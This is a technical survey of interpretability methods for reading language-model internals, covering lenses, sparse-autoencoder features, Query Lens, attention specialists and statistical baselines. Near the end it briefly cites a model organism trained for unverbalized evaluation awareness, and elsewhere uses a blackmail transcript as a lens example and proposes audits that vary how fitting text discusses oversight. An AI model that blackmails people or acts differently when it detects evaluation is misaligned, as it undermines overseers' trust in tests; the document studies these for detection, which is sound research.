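Something similar happened with the "primary" feature in Gemma-2 2B. When Arad and colleagues strengthened it, the model repeated "school", yet the feature's output score was almost zero. That score is the change in

P = (1 − r/|V|)p

when the feature is strengthened, where p is the probability of the best-ranked token on the feature's list of 20, r is that token's rank and |V| is the size of the vocabulary. "School" wasn't among the listed top tokens, so its rise contributed nothing.

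A feature with a low output score can therefore still have an effect, but the list doesn't predict what that effect is. Input scores are high in early layers and output scores are high in late ones, so Arad and colleagues conclude that early features mainly detect patterns in the input and late ones drive the output. But output scores may rise partly because the lists become more accurate near the output, where fewer blocks can transform what a feature adds.

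A few features have high input and output scores, and they too tend to promote words that go with their top tokens. The top token for one layer-18 feature is "contact", but strengthening the feature made the model write "lenses", which is further down the list. Arad and colleagues checked this pattern with pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often two words occur together than chance would predict. Features with high input scores produced words that went with their top token more often than features with low input scores and high output scores did.

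The output score is useful for *steering*, or strengthening a feature to push generated text toward a concept. Arad and colleagues counted how many listed tokens appeared in each generated text. Without selection, the average was about 0.5 to 0.6. Keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.9 raised it to 1.1 to 1.4, while random selections of the same size brought no significant improvement. Some of the gain came from choosing later layers, since features from roughly the last 40 percent of layers already averaged about 0.8. The test is also somewhat circular, because the score and the measure of success depend on the same list of tokens.

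AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, is more independent. It uses a language model to judge whether a text expresses the concept, reads fluently and follows the instructions. In the instruction-tuned Gemma-2 9B, selecting only features with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the result from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. These are improvements by factors of 1.9 and 1.2 over Arad and colleagues' own results without selection. The paper's headline figure, a two- to threefold improvement, is higher because it uses AxBench's original results as the baseline, and those were lower. Asking for the concept in the prompt still worked much better, with scores of about 1.07.

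Neither layer is early, so these results don't show how to steer with an early feature. That requires knowing which tokens the feature promotes after the later layers have processed it.

### How Query Lens includes the later layers

Lee, Bang and colleagues compute this total effect in *Query Lens* (ICML 2026). They call a feature's encoder direction its *key* and its decoder direction its *value*.

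To list the tokens that a feature promotes:

1. Run the model on ordinary text and save the states that enter each block. Lee and colleagues used 1,024 samples of 32 tokens.
2. Start with the decoder direction, u = d.
3. At each later block, replace u with u + Ju, where J is the block's Jacobian at the saved state.
4. Multiply the final u by the unembedding matrix and take the 25 highest-scoring tokens.

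Step 3 includes every path through the later blocks without listing them. Standard software can compute Ju without building the matrix J, so following one feature to the output takes about as much compute as one ordinary pass through those layers. This is similar to applying the Jacobian lens to a decoder direction, although the Jacobian lens also averages over effects on later positions.

To list the tokens that activate a feature, the method starts with the encoder direction and works backward to the embedding, replacing the vector w with w + Jᵀw at each block. It then compares the result with the change in the embedding from replacing the current token x with a candidate t:

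(e_t − e_x) / ‖e_t − e_x‖

Here e_t and e_x are the two tokens' embeddings. The best candidates are the tokens that would most increase the feature's activation if substituted. The calculation uses the activation before the function σ, because σ sets most features to zero, and the slope there would also be zero.

For one feature at layer 0 of GPT-2 small, the logit weights favor unrelated tokens such as "SCP", "Haram" and "soDeliveryDate". With the later layers included, the top tokens are "forestry", "deforestation" and "forests". The encoder side can improve in the same way. For a feature at layer 2, multiplying the encoder direction directly by the embeddings gives fragments such as "earch" and "endish", whereas Query Lens gives "route", "routes" and "routing".

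Lee and colleagues tested the lists on sparse features from four models. Their input score, like Arad and colleagues', is the share of a feature's most strongly activating tokens that appear on the list. For their output score, which differs from Arad and colleagues', they strengthened each feature on 100 neutral prompts, found the 25 tokens whose ranks rose most, and measured the share of these that were on the list, so indirect effects on unexpected words also affect the score.

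| Model | Input score, direct projection | Input score, Query Lens | Output score, direct projection | Output score, Query Lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 7.8% | 39.3% | 12.6% | 15.2% |
| Gemma-3 270M | 0.7% | 21.8% | 6.1% | 10.6% |
| Gemma-3 1B | 1.7% | 14.1% | 7.8% | 9.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.9% | 21.7% | 8.3% | 9.4% |

The input columns use encoder directions and the output columns use decoder directions. The improvement is large for inputs but modest for outputs, and the confidence intervals for the two output scores overlap in Gemma-3 1B and Qwen3-1.7B. Even at the best output score, 15.2 percent, the list contained only about four of the 25 tokens that steering promoted most.

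The lists also became easier to interpret. A language model rated from 0 to 10 how well each list fit a single theme, and the average rating for output lists rose from 4.9 to 6.0 in GPT-2 small and from 5.1 to 7.0 in Qwen3-1.7B. The output scores are the better test, because a clear theme isn't evidence of accuracy.

The tuned lens did no better than the logit lens on output scores. Lee and colleagues point out that it was trained on whole states, which combine many active features, so its map may not suit a single decoder direction. Its constant term is also a problem because it adds the same token scores to every feature's list.

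### How much this helps early features

Lee and colleagues compared three calculations for features at four depths of Gemma-3 1B, which has 26 layers. One included only the direct effect. The first-order version added each later block's response to the feature but left out responses to other responses, such as J₂J₁d. The full version included those too.

| Layer | Output score, direct | Output score, first-order | Output score, full | Relative variance, full |
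|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.0% | 4.6% | 4.6% | 0.89 |
| 13 | 3.8% | 7.2% | 7.2% | 0.71 |
| 17 | 15.4% | 17.4% | 16.1% | 0.51 |
| 22 | 18.3% | 17.6% | 15.6% | 0.20 |

At layer 7, including the later blocks more than quadrupled the score, but only to 4.6 percent of 25 tokens, or just over one token. Neither list is therefore much help in predicting what steering such a feature will do. At layer 22, the logit weights alone scored highest.

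The relative variance helps to explain both results. If g is the vector that a feature becomes by the last layer in a given context, and μ is its average over contexts, then

relative variance = E‖g − μ‖² / E‖g‖²

A relative variance of 0 means the later layers transform the feature the same way in every context, and a value near 1 means the result depends almost entirely on the context. At layer 7 the value was 0.89, so no single list can describe the feature's effect on every text. At layer 22 there was little indirect effect, and including it mostly added noise. The first-order version had a relative variance of only 0.32 at layer 7 and did at least as well as the full version at every depth.

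This variation between contexts doesn't make the lists unstable, because an average can be reproducible even when the individual cases differ widely. In GPT-2 small, Lee and colleagues repeated the calculation with three separate samples of text. On average, 89 percent of the tokens that appeared on any of the three output lists appeared on all three.

The comparison covers few of the lowest layers. Lee and colleagues sampled every layer in only one of their four main models, GPT-2 small, and their samples from the other three began more than a quarter of the way up. All four models also have tied embeddings, so the results don't show how well the method works on an early feature of an untied model such as Llama-3.1-8B.

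In another experiment, the researchers fitted a map from features in an earlier layer of GPT-2 small to a later layer's first-order responses, for each of the 66 pairs of layers. Each map could use only 64 of the vector's 768 dimensions, yet on average it accounted for 57 percent of the responses' squared length on new features. Maps to the same later layer had an average overlap of 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.15 for maps to different layers. Random sets of 64 dimensions would overlap by about 0.08.

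Lee and colleagues take this as evidence for their *Subspace Channel Hypothesis*, which holds that each layer reads features through its own small set of directions. However, their overlap measure compares the column spaces of the maps, which contain the responses a layer writes. Two maps to the same layer could have overlapping column spaces even if the layer read the two sets of features along different directions. Comparing the row spaces, which contain the directions a map reads, would be a better test.

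### How the next layer's attention uses a feature

A feature can also matter without promoting any recognizable token, by changing how much weight attention heads give to each position. In each head, the position that collects information supplies a *query* vector, and each position it can draw on supplies a *key* vector. The larger the dot product of the query and a key, the more weight the head gives to that key's position.

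The second experiment in Liu and Deng's study projects features onto these vectors. If d_i and d_j are two features' decoder directions, the score for one head in the next layer is

q_i = Norm(d_i)W_Q

k_j = Norm(d_j)W_K

s_ij = (q_i · k_j) / √d_head

where W_Q and W_K are the head's query and key matrices, Norm is the normalization before attention, and d_head is the length of a query vector. Liu and Deng computed this for every pair of features and applied softmax to each row, to simulate how a query feature would divide its attention among all the key features. They then identified two kinds of specialists:

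- A *query specialist* gives more than 95 percent of its attention to ten key features in at least one head.
- A *key hub* receives on average more than 25 percent of the attention of its ten strongest query features in at least one head.

Both kinds occurred at every depth in Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. Their numbers rose and fell every two layers in the Gemma models but not in Llama. The Gemma models' layers alternate between attention to nearby text and attention to all earlier text, which would explain this pattern.

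Liu and Deng also report that participation in attention peaks in the middle layers. In Gemma, the average score before softmax was negative in early and late layers and strongly positive in between. In Llama, it was negative almost everywhere but largest in magnitude in the middle layers. This is weaker evidence than the counts of specialists, because softmax ignores any constant added to all of a query's scores, so a query's average score doesn't affect where its attention goes. Liu and Deng use this to explain why Llama's scores can be negative, but it applies to Gemma's as well.

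The simulation is also unrealistic because a real position has many active features at once. Liu and Deng therefore ablated specialists on real text and measured the change in attention. They compared each specialist with a non-specialist control, matched as in their experiment on output tokens. The median effect was 43 to 2,161 times as large for query specialists and 9 to 37 times as large for key hubs, depending on the model, layer and setup. The control was again probably less active, so the true ratios may be smaller. Still, such large differences make it likely that these features direct attention.

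A third experiment examined how this role relates to having coherent tokens. In Gemma, and in Llama from layer 11 on, features with coherent output tokens tended to have lower attention scores than the rest. Before layer 11, however, Llama's features with coherent input tokens could have higher scores than the others. Liu and Deng suggest that recognizing tokens and preparing them for later use rely heavily on attention. If so, an early Llama feature whose logit weights look random may be helping later positions attend to a particular word.

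### Do features persist from layer to layer?

If an early feature kept the same direction up to the last layer, its logit weights would stay the same too. Whether features persist therefore affects how far we can trust a direct projection. The evidence on persistence is mixed, partly because researchers have measured it in different ways.

Studies that compare neighboring layers tend to find that many features persist from one layer to the next. In *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, Lerner, Balcells and colleagues correlated the activations of features in adjacent layers and found that a considerable number kept much the same meaning. Others were new, and some of these behaved like logical combinations of earlier features, for example by firing only when two of them were active. Some features also became more specialized in later layers.

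Features can also be matched using only their weights. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025) describes multiplying the decoder directions of one layer by the encoder directions of another. The product is high when the first feature writes what the second detects. Citing earlier work, the paper reports that most residual-stream features change relatively little across layers. *Mechanistic Permutability* (2024) pairs each feature with one in the next layer and finds that accurate matching becomes harder when more than 100 features are active at a time.

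The most persistent features usually represent single tokens. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, the pairs of layer 5 and layer 6 features with the most similar directions were overwhelmingly features for names such as "Cruz", "Matt" and "Scott". This persistence is not evidence of an early prediction, because the model may just be keeping the identity of the current token available. In a model with tied embeddings, the feature's logit weights would then favor that token at every layer.

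A failed match is also hard to interpret. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) trained two autoencoders on the same data from Llama 3 8B with different random starting values, and only 30 percent of their features matched. A feature may therefore lack a counterpart in the next layer because of the autoencoders rather than the model.

In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) avoided having to match features between layers by training one autoencoder on the states of all layers. Each feature has the same encoder and decoder directions at every layer, so one can check where it is active. They expected features to switch on at some layer and stay on. Across ten million tokens, most features were active at several layers. On any single prompt, however, most were active at only one layer, which could differ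 between prompts.

The variance of the layer number, weighted by how active a feature is at each layer, measures how widely the feature's activity is spread across layers. If a feature is active only at layer 3 for one token and only at layer 9 for another, equally strongly, the variance is 9 across both tokens but 0 for each token separately. In the Pythia models, the average variance for one feature across all tokens was 54 to 88 percent of the total variance over all features. The average variance for one feature on one token was only about 1 to 10 percent of that feature's variance across tokens.

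A change of coordinates between layers could produce this result, because the same content would then need a different feature at each depth. To test this, Lawson and colleagues transformed the states with the published tuned-lens maps, passed the transformed states to the autoencoder, and inverted the maps afterward. Activity on a single token spread over more layers, but the overall pattern remained. Across tokens, the share of variance fell to between 37 and 41 percent. However, tuned-lens maps are fitted to predict the output, so they may not align everything a state contains.

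These findings are more compatible than they look. Matching can pair two features whose directions differ slightly, whereas a multi-layer autoencoder may represent the same gradual change by switching from one feature to another. A feature that closely resembles its match in the next layer may still change a lot over twenty layers. Even if its direction never changed, its logit weights would not show how the later blocks respond to it.

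### Features and Jacobian-lens directions

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* uses the Jacobian lens to estimate how many features have effects that words can describe. Gurnee and colleagues multiplied each decoder direction by the average Jacobian and the unembedding matrix, then measured the excess kurtosis of the resulting scores. A high value means the feature lines up with a few Jacobian-lens directions.

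Most features had low values. The share that passed the researchers' threshold began to rise about a third of the way through the model and peaked at about 15 percent of the dictionary. That share excludes what they call motor features, which mainly cause the model to output a particular word next. They counted a feature as motor if, in more than 10 percent of its strongest activations, the actual next token was among the feature's top ten lens tokens.

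One feature with a high value fires on phrases such as "strictly positive" and has "limits" and its translations among its top tokens, although the model isn't about to output that word. Features with low values often track syntax or formatting, such as the loop variable in a piece of code or the first digit of a page range. Their top tokens are unrelated to what activates them. A better projection onto the vocabulary may not help with these features, because there may be no word for what they represent.

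In the middle layers, the next feed-forward layer amplified Jacobian-lens directions up to about ten times as much as random ones, and it gave the most amplification to the features most closely aligned with those directions. In the first third of the layers, it amplified Jacobian-lens directions no more than random ones. The lens is noisy at that depth, so this is only weak evidence about what early features represent.

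### Choosing a method

| What one wants to know | Method to start with |
|---|---|
| Which tokens a feature near the output promotes | Logit weights |
| Which tokens an early or middle feature promotes | Query Lens, or its first-order version |
| Which tokens activate a feature | Activating texts, or Query Lens on the encoder direction |
| Whether a feature directs attention | Projection onto the next layer's queries and keys, then ablation |
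| What a feature does in a particular text | Ablation or steering on that text |

In Gemma-3 1B, the logit weights were the best choice at layer 22 of 26 but not at layer 17, so "near the output" may mean only the last few layers. The boundary could be at a different depth in another model. One can find it by strengthening a sample of features at several depths and checking how many of the tokens this promotes appear in each list.

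A direct projection may be enough to identify the inputs of an early feature, as it often was in Llama-3.1-8B, because few blocks lie between the embedding and the feature. But it can fail even at layer 2, as it did for the "route" feature in GPT-2 small. When it fails, Query Lens or a few activating texts would help.

No method yet picks the best calculation for each feature. Lee and colleagues estimate that choosing perfectly among their three versions would add another 1 to 3 percentage points to the output score. Most of an early feature's effect would still be unpredicted, so a claim about which words the feature promotes needs a steering or ablation test on the relevant kind of text.

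## When the top-ranked token misleads

A token can rank first for reasons that have little to do with the idea it suggests. It may repeat part of the input, or the lens may rank it first for any text. It may also be a fragment of a longer word, have a second meaning, or refer to a word later in the text. If the lens was fitted, the ranking may depend on the text used to fit it. Anyone who searches enough readings will also find some apt token by chance.

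### Fragments of longer words

A lens ranks single tokens, so it can't name an idea whose word takes several tokens. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a prompt that the model can complete only by first working out "photosynthesis", for which the Jacobian lens returns "phot". On a transcript involving blackmail, the lens's top tokens are "black" and "ext".

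A fragment's score covers every word that starts with it. If the model's final output gives "black" a probability of 20 percent, that might be 15 percent for the color, 3 for "blackboard" and 2 for "blackmail". At the last layer, one can find the split by appending "black" to the text and running the model again. A layer-8 reading has no equivalent step, so the fragment stays ambiguous.

Scoring a known answer by its first token has the same weakness. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, add up the probabilities of all tokens that can begin the answer, so "P" could count toward "Paris" even though it also begins many other words. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (2025) sums over synonyms in 13 languages and applies a probability threshold of 0.1 to reduce false matches. In early layers, such a threshold would remove the true matches too,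 because even the right answer usually has a probability near zero.

*Semantic Gravity Wells*, the study of forbidden words, handles the problem in two ways. For the model's final output, it multiplies the probability of each spelling of the word by the probability that the word ends there, so that "Paris" counts but "Parisian" does not. For the logit lens it has to use the first token, so it repeats the main analyses on the 1,071 of its 2,500 prompts with a single-token target. The results barely change. For instance, telling the model not to use the word made the word more likely in 30 percent of failures and 12 percent of successes, compared with 27 and 13 percent in the full set. Any study that scores answers by their first token can repeat its analyses on single-token answers in the same way.

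### The template lens

Gurnee and colleagues also built a lens that ranks whole words. Their *template lens* needs no unembedding matrix:

1. Choose a list of words. Theirs had about 12,700 common ones.
2. For each word w, have a language model write short passages that lead up to w without using it, on varied topics and in varied styles.
3. Run the model under study on these passages and average its states at the last position. This gives a vector μ_w for each layer.
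4. Subtract the average μ over the other words, and multiply by the inverse of the states' covariance matrix Σ.
5. Score each word by the dot product of its template with the state.

The template for w is

t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ_w − μ)

where λ is a small number that keeps the inverse stable. The inverse covariance matrix gives less weight to directions in which the states vary a lot anyway. Suppose a state has two uncorrelated coordinates with variances of 4 and 0.25, and both are higher by 1 just before "photosynthesis". Ignoring λ, the template is (0.25, 4). The second coordinate counts 16 times as much, because an increase of 1 is much more unusual there.

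Stein's lemma, which relates the average Jacobian to a regression, motivates the template. The template would equal the average gradient of the probability of w if the states were Gaussian and that probability depended only on the current state, but neither assumption holds exactly.

On the two examples above, the template lens returns "blackmail" and "photosynthesis" as whole words. It also works for interventions. The model answers "Russian" when asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*. Swapping the template for "Tchaikovsky" with the one for "Beethoven" changes the answer to "German", but swapping the Jacobian-lens directions for "tch" and "beeth" does not.

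Gurnee and colleagues compared the two lenses on 126 multi-step prompts whose intermediate concepts had one to four tokens. The Jacobian lens often ranked single-token concepts in its top ten, but its success rate fell sharply for longer ones. Averaging its scores over a word's tokens didn't help. The template lens did about equally well at every length. Swaps on 112 pairs of concepts showed the same pattern. For single-token concepts, the lenses performed similarly, and which did better depended on the prompt set.

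The template lens has several faults. Like the tuned lens, it sometimes skips to the answer in early layers, whereas the Jacobian lens would show an intermediate concept later on. This is a serious drawback for finding out when the model works something out. At the final layer, the model's actual next word was in the top ten only 67 percent of the time, even counting only words on the list. A few words also ranked high on many transcripts for no apparent reason, and the researchers deleted them. The lens also needs a few hundred runs of the model for each word, or several million for the whole list.

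An extension, the *oracle lens*, doesn't need a list. It trains one model to turn phrases into template vectors and another to propose phrases whose vectors roughly add up to the given state. On the blackmail transcript, it produced "blackmail him by revealing". On average, the phrases accounted for 31 percent of the variance in rescaled states, so they leave out most of what a state contains.

### One token, several meanings

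The token "bug" has a single column in the unembedding matrix, so it gets one score whether the text is about insects or software. *Sparse Readout Prism*, a 2026 paper by He, Shen and colleagues, splits that score into parts. The researchers train a sparse autoencoder on the columns of the unembedding matrix instead of on the model's states. The autoencoder rewrites the column of each token v as

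u_v = μ + Σ_i z_{v,i} d_i + r_v

Here μ is the average column, the d_i are feature directions shared by all tokens, z_{v,i} is the amount of feature i in token v, and r_v is the part the reconstruction misses. In the Qwen3.5-2B version, each token uses at most 256 of the 65,536 features.

Let h be the vector that a lens multiplies by the unembedding matrix, after normalization and any fitted map. The token's logit is then

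h · u_v = h · μ + Σ_i z_{v,i}(h · d_i) + h · r_v

and each term in the sum is one feature's contribution. If one compares two tokens A and B, the average column cancels:

h · (u_A − u_B) = Σ_i (z_{A,i} − z_{B,i})(h · d_i) + h · (r_A − r_B)

Suppose "bug" contains 2 units of an insect feature and 3 units of a software feature. In a text about software, h · d is 0.5 for the insect feature and 4 for the software feature. In a text about insects, the two values are swapped.

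| Text | Insect feature's contribution to "bug" | Software feature's contribution to "bug" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| About software | 1 | 12 | 13 |
| About insects | 8 | 1.5 | 9.5 |

The token scores high in both texts, but for different reasons.

The paper's main example is the prompt "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a". In Qwen3.5-2B, the logit lens scores "bug" 20.37 above "insect". The feature contributions to this difference add up to 20.43, leaving a remainder of −0.06, and the largest come from features related to software defects. After "The child watched a tiny crawling", features for mosquitoes, bees and beetles support "bug" over "error". The reconstruction is less accurate for this prompt, accounting for 6.2 of the actual difference of 7.7.

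He and colleagues tested the reconstruction more broadly on 8,009 score differences from six models. A reconstruction passed if it had the correct sign and was off by less than half of the true difference. Between 72 and 81 percent passed, depending on the model, compared with 58 to 67 percent for the best of six simpler methods. The pass rate was 23 percent in the group with the smallest differences and 97 percent in the group with the largest. In a separate test on five models, the reconstruction had the correct sign in 94 percent of comparisons between the first- and fifth-ranked tokens, but in 82 percent of those between the first and second. The method is therefore least reliable for explaining why the top token scored slightly higher than the second.

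The word-sense test used CoarseWSD-20, a set of texts in which 20 ambiguous words have labeled meanings. For each meaning, the researchers used the training texts to pick the eight features whose contributions differed most between that meaning and the word's other meanings. They then assigned each new text to the meaning whose eight features contributed most.

| What the prediction uses | Qwen3.5-2B | Qwen3.5-9B | R1-Distill-Llama-8B |
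|---|---|---|---|
| Eight features per meaning | 89.9% | 92.3% | 79.8% |
| Eight features chosen with shuffled labels | 40.8% | 40.7% | 42.2% |
| All feature contributions | 94.7% | 97.0% | 89.2% |
| The whole vector h | 95.8% | 97.1% | 92.0% |

The figures are averages over the meanings, so common meanings don't dominate. The Llama column covers only the 13 words that are single tokens in that model. The high scores in the last row show that the vector itself distinguishes the meanings. The method is useful for showing which features of a token's score reflect the meanings.

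A chart of these contributions with only six bars leaves out a lot, because it typically takes 65 to 107 features to account for 80 percent of the total absolute contribution. Retraining the autoencoder also changes the features. For a given comparison, a new dictionary found 72 to 75 percent of the related tokens that two others had both found, but it could divide them among features differently.

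The method decomposes any score a lens produces, including a wrong one. He et al. measured its accuracy on the vectors that reach the unembedding matrix at the end of the model. If an early-layer lens uses the wrong coordinates, the score will be meaningless even though the method decomposes it accurately.

### The text used to fit the lens

A fitted lens also depends on the text used to fit it. He et al. fitted Jacobian lenses for Ministral-3-8B on 100 English texts and on 100 Chinese texts, then applied both to the same states from 80 prompts. They fitted a second lens for each language on different texts to see how much the choice of texts within a language matters.

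| Lenses compared | Layer 22 | Layer 26 | Layer 28 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English and Chinese, first pair | 100% | 85% | 66% | 64% |
| English and Chinese, second pair | 100% | 85% | 70% | 65% |
| English and English | 8% | 1% | 1% | 4% |
| Chinese and Chinese | 10% | 6% | 2% | 5% |

Each percentage is the share of prompts on which the two lenses disagreed about the top token. At layer 22, the English and Chinese lenses disagreed on every prompt.

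On Qwen3.5-9B, English and Chinese lenses disagreed on 51 to 80 percent of prompts, depending on the layer. Using 300 texts instead of 100 made little difference, so the cause isn't too little text. English and German lenses disagreed on up to 87 percent, so the problem doesn't require a difference in script. English and Chinese lenses fitted by regression, which are closer to the tuned lens, disagreed on up to 94 percent.

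The English and Chinese lenses can return different words for the same content. On a Chinese prompt about the capital of the UK, the English lens returned "London" at layer 26 of Qwen3.5-9B, and the Chinese lens returned the Chinese word for London. The same feature contributed most to both scores. When the two lenses returned different words, they shared a top contributing feature in 44 percent of cases on Qwen and about 60 percent on Ministral. In the remaining cases, the words may have reflected different content.

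A plausible explanation is that English words tend to follow English text, so the average Jacobian from that text measures which English words a state makes more likely. A state that represents London would then get an English name from one lens and a Chinese name from the other.

One can check a reading for this problem by fitting a second lens on text in another language and, for comparison, refitting the lens in the same language. Fitting one lens on 100 texts for a 9-billion-parameter model took about 11 hours on a single NVIDIA A40 GPU. He et al. suggest a similar test for safety audits, varying how often the fitting text discusses oversight. The lowest layers they tested were 21 and 22, so the size of the effect in early layers is still unknown.

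### Does a model think in English?

The claim that language models think in English rests partly on logit lens readings. In 2024, Chris Wendler and colleagues applied the logit lens to Llama-2 and found that the intermediate layers often favored English words before the model answered in another language. Although the logit lens isn't fitted to any text, it still isn't neutral, because some words may be easier than others to read out with the unembedding matrix.

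Bayazit and colleagues applied the logit lens, the tuned lens, and a Gaussian mixture model to the same states of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The mixture model identifies the language whose typical states a given state most resembles, without decoding the state into words. On exam questions in ten languages other than English, the logit lens favored English far more than the other two methods did. The tuned lens favored the language of the question, possibly because its training pulls every reading toward the final output. There is no independent record of a model's internal language, so the comparison can't show which method is right.

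The probability of English words also depends on the model. In translation tasks where neither the source nor the target language was English, it stayed fairly high in Llama-2-7B. It was lower in Aya-23-8B and lowest in Apertus-8B, both of which are more multilingual than Llama-2-7B.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* provides stronger evidence than a lens reading alone. On a Chinese prompt asking for the opposite of "small", the Jacobian lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger" alongside the Chinese answer. Swapping the directions for "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer" changed the answer to the Chinese word for "long", so the model uses something along those directions. But the swap would work just as well if a lens fitted on Chinese text gave the same directions Chinese names, and the result would then equally support the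 conclusion that the model thinks in Chinese. Repeating the swap with directions from a Chinese lens would help show whether the English label means anything.

*Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) provides evidence for an English default using both the logit lens and activation patching. With Norwegian Nynorsk as the target language, the probability of English function words rose from 0.012 at layer 16 to 0.47 at layer 22, then fell to 0.03 by layer 33. With Russian as the target, the probability of Cyrillic tokens stayed at 0.10 or below through layer 23 and reached 0.97 at layer 33. Patching placed the start of these changes at mostly the same depths. These results support an English phase in that model's middle layers, but not in its early layers.

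A token may not identify a single language. Japanese and Chinese share many characters, so *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) distinguishes only English from non-English tokens in its readings.

### The next token or a later one

The Jacobian lens averages over effects on all later positions, so a word may rank high because the model will write it soon, or might, even if it isn't the next token. People often overlook this and take a reading at one position as a guess about the next token. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to complete a couplet that began "The soldier marched into the night," the lens showed "fight" at the start of the second line. The model then wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." The reading matched the end of the line, but it would be marked wrong if scored against the next token.

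Some top-ranked words never appear in the output. Gurnee and colleagues told the same model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". Partway through "crookedly", "orange" was the top token at a range of layers. The reading switched to "edly", the rest of the word being copied, only in the last few layers.

Yan and colleagues tried to separate next-token content from other concepts by changing which pairs of positions go into the average, but the two are evidently hard to separate this way. Leaving out each position's effect on itself made the lens worse at predicting the next token, as intended. The actual next token ranked first in an average of 0.63 consecutive layers at the end of the stack, down from 0.94. But the lens also found intermediate concepts at fewer combinations of layer and position, 15.0 instead of 18.7. Keeping only the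 effects on the same position also lowered that count, to 17.1.

The other lenses score the next token, but the states they read can also contain information about later tokens. Koyena Pal and colleagues studied this early on in *Future Lens* (2023). According to *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025), they trained an affine probe to predict a model's output four tokens ahead from a single state, and the probe succeeded only at some layers. A later study found little information about later tokens in small models and a modest amount in larger ones.

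In ordinary text, a model's internal states carry little information about tokens far ahead. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained probes on the states of Qwen, Gemma and Llama models to predict tokens at various distances. Accuracy fell steadily with distance, and at eight tokens ahead it was no better than guessing from word frequencies. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) reports a similar decline in written reasoning. For the next two tokens, the right one was among the top five guesses more than half the time. Predictions further ahead were accurate only in highly regular tasks.

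Rhyme is an exception. Ma and Rui used probes to predict the rhyming word of a couplet from the state at the line break, on average eight tokens before the word appeared. They then replaced that state with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, up to 63 percent of the completions then followed the new rhyme. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the replacement had almost no effect at any layer, even though the probes could detect the rhyme there. Those models instead used the last word of the first line when they had to produce the rhyme.

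To find out which position a reading refers to, one can let the model continue and check the top-ranked token against each of the next ten or so tokens. The match rates should be compared with word frequencies, because "the" appears in most continuations. Replacing the planned word in the model's internal representation is a more direct test. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "fight" with "light", the line ended in "morning light" instead of "coming fight", so the planned word had also affected the word before it.

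### Apt words by chance

A model with 32 layers gives 640 readings on a prompt of 20 tokens. If one looks at the top ten tokens of each, there are 6,400 places where an apt word could appear. Suppose every list were a random draw from a vocabulary of V tokens. The chance that at least one of m acceptable tokens appears somewhere in N lists of length k is about

1 − (1 − mk/V)^N

With V = 131,072, the vocabulary size of Ministral-3-8B, this gives:

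| Acceptable tokens | At least one match in a top ten | At least one match at rank 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 22% | 2% |
| 20 | 62% | 9% |
| 50 | 91% | 22% |

A reader can easily end up accepting twenty tokens. "Paris" can have several, with and without a capital letter or a leading space, and also accepting "France", "French" or "Eiffel" soon brings the total to twenty. A reader who decides which tokens are apt after seeing the lists has no fixed number of acceptable tokens, m, and can nearly always find a match.

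Real readings aren't random draws. Neighboring layers often repeat the same tokens, so there are fewer independent chances than the formula assumes. On the other hand, some tokens rank high on many texts, and words related to the topic are likely to appear whether or not the model uses them. The formula is a warning about the size of the search, but the baseline to report has to come from data:

1. Fix the acceptable tokens, layers, positions and k before looking at the readings.
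2. Count the prompts for which the right concept appears.
3. Count again with the same readings, but pair each prompt with the concept of another prompt in the set.
4. Report both rates.

If the right concept appears for 30 of 50 prompts and a mismatched concept appears for 25, the readings provide little evidence about the concepts. Each lens needs its own baseline, because a lens that returns more topical words will match both right and mismatched concepts more often. These baselines matter for scores that count matches over every layer and position, like the one Yan and colleagues used.

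What a comparison can show depends on its baseline. When Gurnee and colleagues tested whether Claude models can hold a concept in mind, they counted a success if the concept ranked first at any layer and position. This almost never happened without an instruction, which rules out chance. But merely mentioning the concept in the prompt produced nearly as many successes as telling the model to focus on it, at least for words and arithmetic results, so most of the effect came from the mention.

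*Semantic Gravity Wells* shows how a missing baseline can create a false explanation. When instructed not to use a word, the model attended more to that word than to "Do not" in 90 percent of the cases where it used the word anyway and 93 percent of the cases where it avoided it. Looking only at the failures would make this attention seem to be their cause.

A list of relevant words can also fail as a detector. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used Jacobian-lens scores for word lists to predict when a specially trained model would produce a certain marker. Anthropic's word list had a median AUC of 0.531 across four benchmarks, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect prediction. An extended list had a median of 0.717, but scored only 0.516 on one benchmark.

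The most basic control is an untrained model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after an experiment in which standard brain-scan analyses found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. It points out that probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. For a lens, one could randomize the weights of the layers below the point where the lens is applied, keep the original unembedding matrix, and repeat the search with the same word list.
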